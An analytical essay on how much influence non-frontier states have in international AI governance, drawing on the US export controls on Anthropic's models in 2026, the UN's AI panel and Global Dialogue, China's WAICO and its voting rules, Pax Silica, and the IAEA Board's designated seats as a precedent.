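# Tiered Membership in International AI Governance and the Influence of Non-Frontier States

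## Which states count as frontier states, and what influence means

An international body has tiered membership when it gives different classes of member different seats, votes, vetoes or access to information. The best-known example is the United Nations Security Council, where only the five permanent members, not the ten elected ones, can veto a resolution. The idea comes up in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) because a few states host the companies that build the most capable systems, while most other states have little say over how those companies develop or release them. The states that host these companies are called frontier states, and in 2026 they are chiefly the United States and China. All other states, from those that make chip equipment to the least developed countries, are non-frontier states.

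A tiered body might attract frontier states by giving them more rights than other states, while still giving the others some. To judge how much those lesser rights are worth, it helps to know what a non-frontier state can do without any.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the American AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. One was Mythos 5, which was so good at finding flaws in computer code that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. The other was Fable 5, a more constrained version for the general public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was an "is-informed" letter, which required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere in the world access to the models. Lawfare describes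 this as the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that the trigger was an Amazon researcher's report of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the flaw was narrow and that the letter gave no specifics. It also explained that the ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

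The order affected more than ordinary subscribers abroad. Anthropic had already let organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators in health care, communications, power and water, use Mythos to scan their systems for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos. It received an offer in early June and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

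No foreign government appears to have had a say before the order went out, though several sought one afterwards. Britain spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption that would restore its access to Fable. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one. Britain was refused even though its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to probe Fable's safeguards before the launch.

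The European Commission responded more publicly. Two days after the order, its spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Foo and Bayer, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). The G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies, then met at Évian in France. Over dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that "trusted partners" be given access. The leaders closed the summit with a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI, though the G7 has no formal powers (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

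Nine days later, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. His letter waived the licence requirement only for the entities on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Chatham House notes that every organisation on the list was American. On 30 June the department lifted the controls altogether, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

Foreign pressure may have shortened the ban, but there are other good explanations. Anthropic's executives were negotiating with the Commerce Department throughout, and dozens of security specialists, some from large American firms, had signed an open letter against the restrictions. While the ban was still in force, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials expected any rollback to apply globally and not to favour particular allies. The final outcome matched that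 expectation. Commerce can still withdraw access again when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Where the frontier lies

The usual measures of the frontier are models and computing power. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable new models from US institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from all of Europe. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing performance in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15 percent. These shares are rough because Epoch's data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's clusters. Both counts are old for such a fast-moving field, but the ranking has held. In August 2026, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* still placed advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability primarily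 in the same two countries.

Counting models leaves some cases unclear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and Japan has Sakana AI. The heads of all three firms attended the Évian summit, where Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, grouped them among the "smaller AI labs". The events of June suggest that whether a government can stop or permit the release of a leading model by its own order is a more practical criterion than the number of laboratories in the state. The US government could do this, but the British government could not, even with a leading laboratory in London and a testing institute that had worked on the model in question.

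For bargaining purposes, the main difference among non-frontier states is whether they supply something that frontier developers need, since a supplier can in principle withhold it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make much of the specialised memory used in AI processors. The United Arab Emirates offers capital, energy and sites for data centres, and Norway offers sites and power. States like these are often called middle powers, although the label also covers states such as Britain and Canada, whose influence comes more from research, markets and alliances. Most states supply nothing that frontier developers need. They buy or download AI made elsewhere, choosing between proprietary American systems and Chinese models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

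A state can have leverage without using it. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on AI supply chains, while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models. They may have expected cooperation to restore that access sooner, but they obtained no public commitment in return. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that partners should be part of the process so that controls would not be "something that gets imposed". His comment suggests that the UAE, although a supplier, does not yet have a say in those controls.

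Other governments looked for an outside option, the negotiators' term for what a state can obtain if it stays out of an agreement or leaves it. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that India began work on domestically controlled AI infrastructure to soften the effect of any future cut-off. Canada had announced a plan earlier in June to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, used the Anthropic episode to argue that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". These plans will take years, and until they deliver, a state that refuses or leaves a bad agreement on AI will have a very weak outside option.

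### The count of 118 states

According to the most widely quoted figure on exclusion from AI governance, 118 of the UN's 193 member states took part in none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, gives this figure and also reports that only seven states took part in all of the initiatives.

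The advisory body chose initiatives outside the UN that spanned more than one region. They were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and of the G20 group of large economies; the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention; a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI; a 2023 statement by G7 ministers; the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI safety summit in 2023; and the ministerial statement from the Seoul summit of May 2024. A state generally counted as participating if it had endorsed the relevant document. It did not count merely because the EU or the African Union had joined.

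No more than seven states could have taken part in every initiative, because one of the initiatives belonged to the G7. The seven that did were its members: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The figure of 118 is more informative, because the Bletchley and Seoul documents were not limited to a fixed group of states, but it also depends on which initiatives were sampled. Including regional initiatives would have lowered it.

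The advisory body's count measured presence, which is an imperfect measure of influence. Six of the seven states with a perfect record lost access to Fable and Mythos in June 2026 and could do nothing to prevent it. The decision was made elsewhere, so their presence in all seven forums helped them little. China could never have scored seven, yet nobody would infer that it lacks power over AI. Complete absence does matter, however, because a state outside a forum cannot even object to what happens there.

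The figure of 118 comes from the advisory body's last report and counts nothing after the Seoul summit. Since then the UN has set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel that supplies it with evidence. The Dialogue, which is open to the whole UN membership, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A new count that included it could bring the 118 close to zero. That would not change any state's power over a frontier developer, because, as Chatham House observes, the Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China.

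### Kinds of body and kinds of vote

The members of a multilateral body are governments. Multi-stakeholder governance also includes companies, civil society or experts, either as advisers or with their own seats. Many meetings mix the two. The G7 is multilateral, but its leaders held a working lunch at Évian with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, where the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. The lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*), but few governments of developing countries get to make a proposal to that audience. Opening a body to more kinds of participant can widen its range of views, but it can also give frontier states more influence, because the companies best able to take part are mostly theirs.

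A member's decision rights are its formal powers to propose, vote on, block or amend a body's decisions. Under weighted voting, members hold different numbers of votes, usually according to their contributions, economic size or use of a service. A supermajority is any threshold above one half, such as two thirds or 85 percent. A blocking minority is a group with enough votes to keep a proposal below the threshold. Under consensus, a body adopts a decision when no member present formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity because silence and absence both count as acceptance. Separate majorities require enough support in each of two or more groups of members, called chambers, so no chamber can carry a decision alone.

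These are all formal rules, and a state's actual influence may differ from them. A state may never dare to use its veto, and one without a vote may get its way because the others need its money.

### Voice, influence and benefit

Voice is the chance to attend, speak and vote. Influence is a change in what a body decides, or in what its members do, that would not have happened without a given member's participation. A benefit is something a state receives, such as access to models, income, technology or training. Transferring benefits by agreement to states that do not build frontier systems is usually called benefit sharing.

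States often have one of the three without the others, though diplomats tend to treat them as a package. The EU's offer of Mythos in early June was a benefit without influence over release. The Union had no control over the decision that took the benefit away, and had to wait for someone else to reverse it. The UK's testing institute had something close to voice, since Anthropic listened to its findings, but the arrangement depended on goodwill. Later in 2026 Anthropic released an updated model, Mythos 5.1, without giving the institute a chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth". A state can also have influence without benefit. For example, a small state might help to tighten a safety rule and gain only a somewhat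 safer world, which it shares with everybody else.

For a country with few computers and engineers, benefits such as a reliable supply of AI services could still matter more than a vote on testing standards. But benefits are poor evidence of who decides, because a generous frontier state can hand them out while keeping every decision to itself.

### Four tests of influence

To distinguish influence from things that resemble it, it helps to ask whether non-frontier states can put a matter on the agenda, block a decision or change its content, and whether frontier states then carry out what the body decided.

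Influence over the agenda comes first because a body cannot decide what it never takes up. Non-frontier states have this influence if their proposals reach a decision even when frontier states would have preferred to leave them alone. Those who raised trusted-partner access with Lutnick got a hearing over dinner within three days of the order, but the Americans were free not to answer.

Blocking is easier to observe when it happens in public, as when a vote fails or a member objects. Much of it is never visible, because sponsors do not bring forward proposals they expect to be defeated. A short list of vetoes can therefore mean either that the veto is worthless or that everyone respects it, and telling which requires drafts, minutes or the recollections of people who were there. The question hardly arose in June 2026, because no foreign government had a formal right to delay the order.

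The best evidence of influence over a text's content comes from comparing drafts to see who asked for a change, who resisted it, and what the final text contains. Similar wording is not enough. The phrase "trusted partners" was used in Évian and again in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, but the list attached to the letter, which included no foreign organisation, is better evidence of the diplomats' influence than the shared phrase.

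The fourth test is the hardest to pass. A frontier state may accept a text and ignore it, or fail to make its companies follow it. It may also comply with a rule that requires only what it was already doing. Influence has to be judged against what the state would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe directly. Reversals are therefore especially good evidence. If a frontier state announced one course, met opposition from non-frontier members and then took another course at some disadvantage to itself, it probably did so because of them. If frontier and non-frontier states wanted the same thing from the start, the outcome is weak evidence of either group's influence.

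Attendance lists, speeches and surveys of delegates do not establish influence, although bodies often offer them as proof of inclusion. A host gives up very little by inviting a state. A speech shows that a delegate had a position, but the body can record it in full and still proceed as planned. Surveys are harder to judge because delegates know things that outsiders do not. But delegates may be satisfied because their government got an outcome that was coming anyway, or because they were treated with respect, and few diplomats tell their government that a meeting achieved nothing. Silence and dissatisfaction do not rule out influence either. A delegation that says little and leaves annoyed may have privately secured the removal of the one clause it cared about.

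## What rights non-frontier states hold in today's AI bodies

Every UN member state can now take part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and many belong to several international AI forums. Members' rights vary widely between these bodies. In the UN bodies, and in a new organisation that China founded in 2026, all states have the same formal rights. In most other AI bodies, a frontier state, a summit host or a group of mostly rich democracies chooses who takes part. None of these bodies has yet made a rule that binds a frontier developer, so members' rights mostly concern reports, declarations and training programmes.

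### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created a scientific panel and the Dialogue in a single resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the aim was to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides.

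The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. A late draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, requires the panel to write a yearly report that summarises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel therefore cannot tell governments how to respond to the risks it describes. The draft gives it no power to demand unpublished information from companies, so it depends on what they choose to release. The draft also excludes military AI from the remit of both UN bodies.

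Under this procedure, the Secretary-General holds an open call, picks 40 experts considering expertise, geography, gender and different levels of technological development, and submits the list to the Assembly. The experts then elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Governments do not get a seat each. Their rights are to vote on the list and to comment when the co-chairs report to the Assembly, at most twice a year.

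The General Assembly approved the first list of panel members by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. Appointments do not require a recorded vote, but the United States asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the list, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Lauren Lovelace, of the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia, China and many developing countries.

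In this case non-frontier states put an item on the UN's agenda and kept it there against the wishes of the United States, a frontier state. However, China, the other frontier state, was on their side, so the vote does not show what they could do against both. The United States also lost little, since the panel cannot inspect a laboratory or delay a release.

The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attend. Under the draft terms, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, again one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, so the developing-country post gives that group a small reserved right over the agenda. Other delegations can lobby the co-chairs, but the draft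 gives them no vote on the topics or the summary.

At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The meeting had nothing to adopt, so both governments could continue as before.

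The draft did foresee governments later negotiating something more substantial, a declaration of "common understandings" on the priorities for AI governance. It would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly can also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Non-frontier states could bargain over the declaration's wording, but it would not bind anyone. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

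Some states may lack the money to use even these modest rights. Under the draft, the Secretary-General was to support both bodies from existing resources, and the text encouraged governments, companies and foundations to pay for the travel of participants from developing countries. A poor state may therefore need a donor to attend the Dialogue, and that donor could be a frontier state or one of its companies.

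### The agreement founding WAICO

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives its members more formal rights than the UN bodies do. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed it in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members.

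SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists the first 37 countries by region: 16 from Asia (where it places Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe. They include large countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. *China's Bid for an AI World Order* (2026), an opinion article in The Astana Times, notes that the United States, India and all EU member states have stayed out.

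According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build their own capacity, coordinate governance rules and technical standards, and encourage joint research and open-source development. Membership is open to any state and the agreement sets no criteria, but existing members must approve each application.

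WAICO has no membership tiers, at least formally. It has only two organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Every member sits on the Council, which elects its own chair with regard to geographical balance. The Council has no permanent seats or inner committee, and members' votes do not depend on their contributions.

Under Article 7, the Council can meet only if two thirds of all members are present. It first tries to reach consensus. If that fails "after every effort has been exhausted", it can adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. A signature alone does not give a state a vote, so the rule's practical effect depends on how many states have ratified the agreement.

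| States that have ratified | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

These figures assume that every member present votes. Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 members and one vote for an organisation of three, but he rounds down where a two-thirds rule requires rounding up. One vote would be enough in an organisation of three only if the other member present abstained and the Council did not count abstentions as votes. The UN General Assembly does not count them, but WAICO's Council has yet to write its rules of procedure.

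With 38 members, 18 states could in theory take a decision for the whole organisation, despite being fewer than half, but only at a poorly attended meeting. If every member attended, 13 votes would be enough to stop a proposal, and there are 13 African states on SESEC's list. Those 13 states could also stop it by staying away, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of a quorum. China has one vote and could do neither alone. Like any other member, it could delay a consensus for as long as the others thought they had not yet exhausted their efforts to reach one.

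WAICO does not yet exist in the full legal sense, because its agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. By 10 November 2026 China had become the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so two more would be enough. Magliveras worries that a Council of three would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation. Another body that China initiated, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, did start with three members. It began work in August 2025 when only China, Nicaragua and Venezuela had ratified its convention, according to PISM, the Polish Institute of International Affairs. Nicaragua and Venezuela have also signed the WAICO agreement.

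Starting with few members would matter because the first members will probably write the rules of procedure, approve the budget and choose the leadership. States that ratify late would join an organisation whose practices they had no part in setting. A signatory that cares about these decisions may gain more from ratifying early than from any later vote.

WAICO members will pay yearly contributions on a scale modelled on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The postal union has ten contribution classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. WAICO's Council will set the amounts and may take a member's level of development into account. With the Council's approval, WAICO can also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, as long as the gifts do not distort its purposes. A member can leave only after giving at least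 a year's notice and paying its contributions.

### An equal vote beside China

China initiated and hosts WAICO, is its only frontier member, and has the most to offer in training, equipment and models. It has no veto, so the other members could outvote it, but whether that would achieve anything depends on the subject of the vote.

Training is one of WAICO's main promises. At the launch, China offered 5,000 training places over five years to participants from developing countries. If the other 37 founding members shared them equally, each would get about 27 a year. The Astana Times article says nobody has made clear whether the places are for degrees, scholarships or short courses. China decided on the number before the Council had met. A majority on the Council could ask for more places or better courses, but it cannot allocate the Chinese government's resources.

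In the Central European Institute of Asian Studies paper *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), research fellow Veronika Blablová writes that, on present evidence, WAICO seems mostly to bring together AI cooperation that China already conducts with individual countries. If she is right, members may receive little that they could not have had without joining. In her view, China stands to gain more partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new openings for its technology.

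SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce genuine pluralism in technical standards or the adoption of Chinese-led standards in practice. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. A government that uses a Chinese model in its hospitals or courts adopts the choices the model's developers made about safety and content, without a Council vote. She also sees a possible benefit. Some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so WAICO's members and many other users would gain if it encouraged stricter testing.

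The agreement gives members no obvious means of enforcing such testing. Magliveras thinks WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. However, its listed functions are to align and coordinate rules, and the AI governance researcher Oybek Khodjaev finds no documented mandate for it to verify anyone's systems. If the Council adopted a safety standard over China's objection, China would have to apply it to its own companies, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the other members could make it do so.

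The other members have some leverage. China has described WAICO as its answer to the demands of developing countries, and it would be embarrassed if few of them ratified or many left. Chinese developers also publish the weights of many of their models, and China cannot switch off a copy that a ministry in Nairobi has already downloaded. A state that relies on such copies is less exposed than the users of Fable and Mythos were in June 2026, though it has no say in whether the next version will be open.

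It will remain unclear how much this leverage is worth until the Council has disagreed about something. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the conference where China launched WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO does offer that, but the first good evidence of influence would be a decision that the Council adopted despite China's opposition and that China then carried out.

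### Pax Silica and Kazakhstan's two memberships

The United States has built its main AI grouping on the opposite principle. Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025, brings together "trusted partners" to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other inputs AI depends on. A state joins by signing a declaration. The US publishes no membership criteria or application procedure, so Khodjaev cannot tell whether an absent state declined to join or never had the chance. By October 2026 there were 25 signatories. A broader document from June, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35.

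Pax Silica aligns policy among its signatories and does not take formal decisions, so it has no known voting rule. It does not inspect AI systems or block their deployment. Several signatories are very important to the supply chain and can presumably bargain with Washington over particular projects. But membership did not give them a right to be consulted on the export controls of June 2026.

The two groupings barely overlap. When Khodjaev compared the lists in July, Kazakhstan was the only one of WAICO's 29 original signatories that had also signed either American document. In late October, it was still the only state in both WAICO and Pax Silica, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, and about three weeks later the country signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

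Kazakhstan has signed large deals with both American and Chinese partners. In June 2026 it signed agreements with Firebird, an American data centre developer, for a site with up to 100,000 Nvidia processors and a planned investment of $10 billion. A month later, alongside the Shanghai conference, it signed more than 70 contracts with Chinese partners worth over $15 billion, though these covered many sectors besides AI. It is hard to tell how much Kazakhstan's memberships contributed to these deals. It signed the Firebird agreements in the same month as Pax Silica, and negotiations on projects of this size usually start long before signing.

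According to RUSI, both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. Neither membership gives Kazakhstan a vote on the next licence. At the Shanghai conference, its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, asked that no country "remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". He sat beside President Xi and spoke second, before the UN Secretary-General, but this prominence was at China's discretion as host.

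Joining both groupings improves Kazakhstan's outside option, since each supplier knows that Kazakhstan can turn to the other. Few states could copy this strategy. Kazakhstan has energy, space for data centres and good relations with both powers, and joining Pax Silica requires US agreement. The other three Central Asian signatories of the WAICO agreement, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, do not appear on either American list.

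### Safety institutes, the OECD partnership and the summits

Technical work on the most advanced models happens in a much smaller group. Government institutes that test AI formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The founding members were the United States and nine other governments or government blocs, mostly rich ones. China was not among them, and Kenya was the only African member.

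The network's members compare testing methods, and a small member can learn things there that it could not work out alone. It may even influence, without a vote, how the others measure a risk. But the network cannot require a company to submit a model, as Britain's institute found with Mythos 5.1.

Fifteen founding members launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) in 2020, and it partnered with the OECD in 2024. States must accept its founding commitments to human rights and shared democratic values before they can take part. Its membership extends beyond Western states. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia joined before signing the WAICO agreement, so a state does not always have to choose between the two camps. Members can shape reports and common definitions, which other governments sometimes copy into their laws. However, the OECD's AI principles are only a recommendation,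 and neither they nor the partnership's work can bind developers.

At the AI summits, the host has most of the power. It sends the invitations and proposes the theme. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and focused on the safety of advanced models. South Korea, France and India followed, and by the New Delhi summit in February 2026 the organisers had replaced "safety" in the title with "impact". A non-frontier state that is rich or large enough to host can therefore have real influence over the agenda for a year.

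Non-frontier states have little influence over what frontier states accept at AI summits. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement, and the other participants could not make them. China signed, but the statement did not bind its companies. Summit declarations are voluntary, and signatories can stop observing them without telling anyone.

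### A comparison of fifteen bodies and documents

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to map all these arrangements together. Four of the five work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The team selected fifteen prominent bodies and documents to represent Western and like-minded groupings, universal bodies, regional strategies of developing countries and Chinese initiatives. They used public sources to score how each one admits members, how much formal structure it has and what it emphasises.

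The score for machinery runs from 0 to 5, with a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Breadth of membership runs from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a universal body. For emphasis, the researchers gave each text 0, 0.5 or 1 on several themes and combined five of them:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Scores can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2. The UN panel and Dialogue, treated as one case, scored 0. GPAI, the OECD principles and the network of safety institutes each scored −1, and the EU's AI Act scored −2.

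On this map, WAICO is open to every state, sets no test of values and puts development first. Only China's own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration without an organisation, shares that position. None of the eight Western-led cases received the top mark for attention to the global divide in AI, whereas the UN, UNESCO, African Union and BRICS texts all did. This helps to explain why WAICO attracted signatures so quickly, since many governments want access to AI more urgently than rules for models they do not build.

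There are good reasons not to rely on the exact numbers. Guey and colleagues concede that they assessed WAICO from a founding statement but several other bodies from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower and more specific. Their sample is small, since an earlier study found more than a hundred institutions in the field. The formula also favors positive scores, because three themes add to the score and only two subtract. A text that fully endorsed all five would score +1 and appear mildly oriented toward development. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI has that score.

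WAICO's score of 1 out of 5 for machinery is out of date because it comes from a draft finished in June 2026, before the agreement was signed. The agreement supplies a charter and voting rules, and it provides for a secretariat and a budget.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about influence. A body gets its point for voting rules whether all members have equal votes or one member has a veto. Breadth measures how many states can join, not what they can change as members. WAICO could therefore get its top mark for openness whether its smaller members have a great deal of influence or none.

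The EU's AI Act, the only case to score 5 for machinery, is also the only one of the fifteen that binds frontier developers directly. This law applies to companies anywhere that offer their models in the EU. The Council of Europe's AI convention would bind states, but Magliveras, writing in 2026, counted no ratifications. None of the governments that adopted the AI Act hosts developers on the scale of the United States or China. Their power over those developers comes from the EU's large market, which a company has to leave if it will not follow the rules. Few other non-frontier states have a market that companies would be so reluctant to lose, and even the EU cannot make the US government allow a model to be offered abroad.

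### The Paris Call and two unfinished proposals

In November 2026, some non-frontier governments tried to deal with the developers more directly. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

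The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. It is notable because American companies made promises to foreign governments without their own government taking part. France or Canada would benefit if it received a warning about a dangerous flaw that it would not otherwise have had. But the companies can decide when testing is appropriate, and firms that already test their models and report incidents may not have to change anything. The Paris Call would also not have protected anyone from the June 2026 order, which Anthropic had to obey.

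Britain wants an agreement that includes the frontier states. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so the talks would bring frontier states together with several large developing countries. But most of the states that the UN's advisory body found missing from AI governance would again have no seat of their own.

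For now the compact is a plan for a negotiation. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order weakens Britain's bargaining position, because a law already in force would give developers and their governments something to negotiate about. If the law has to wait for an agreement, any reluctant participant can delay both.

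On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A Secretary-General can propose such a framework, but governments have to negotiate it and decide whom it binds. His deadline falls in the same General Assembly session as the review of the Global Digital Compact, which would be a natural place to take up the proposal. Non-frontier states have enough votes in the Assembly to adopt a text, as they showed when they appointed the panel, but they could not make the United States follow it. The United States and China have meanwhile opened their own talks.

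## Seats reserved for technically advanced states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has reserved seats for the most technically capable states since 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. States disagreed from the start about who deserved the reserved seats. No AI body yet reserves seats this way, but any that did would probably face similar disagreements.

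### How the IAEA fills its Board

About 180 states belong to the IAEA, and all of them can attend its yearly General Conference, but the 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The Board approves inspection agreements, appoints the Director General with the conference's consent, and can report to the UN Security Council a state that breaks its obligations.

The outgoing Board fills 13 of the seats. Each year it designates the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from any of eight areas of the world that the first ten leave out. It can redesignate the same state indefinitely. The General Conference elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms, and they cannot stand again immediately.

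In 2025–26 the designated members appear to have been Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, based on the membership lists in IAEA (2024) and IAEA (2025). The other states, around 167 of them, share 22 seats. If these seats rotated evenly, each state would serve two years in every fifteen.

A designated seat carries one vote, like any other. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the budget and the choice of Director General need two thirds, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). In June 2026 the Board ordered Iran to account for its enriched uranium by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, as ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution ordering Iran disclosure* (2026) reports. Russia and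 China voted against the order, and at least ten of the votes in favour must have come from elected members. The advantage of a designated seat is permanence, because its holder is present for every negotiation and never has to campaign.

The Board has no agreed measure of "most advanced". Egypt argued in 1956 that states claiming technical superiority should have to prove it, according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's composition. In 1988 a working group tried dividing the seats by six measures, including population, nuclear research and financial contributions, and concluded that no single measure was adequate. An expert group in the 1990s largely agreed on a list of indicators but not on how to weigh them. The sitting Board therefore decides how to interpret the criterion, and designated members hold more than a third of its votes.

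### China's promotion and South Africa's removal

When China joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board agreed unanimously, without discussion, to recommend an additional designated seat for it. The General Conference approved the change that year. By then, developing countries had spent seven years asking for more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. According to Mayhew, Canada questioned whether it was proper to reopen that subject so soon after the Board had made room for China. China gained its seat easily because the existing designated members kept theirs and wanted a nuclear-armed state inside the agency.

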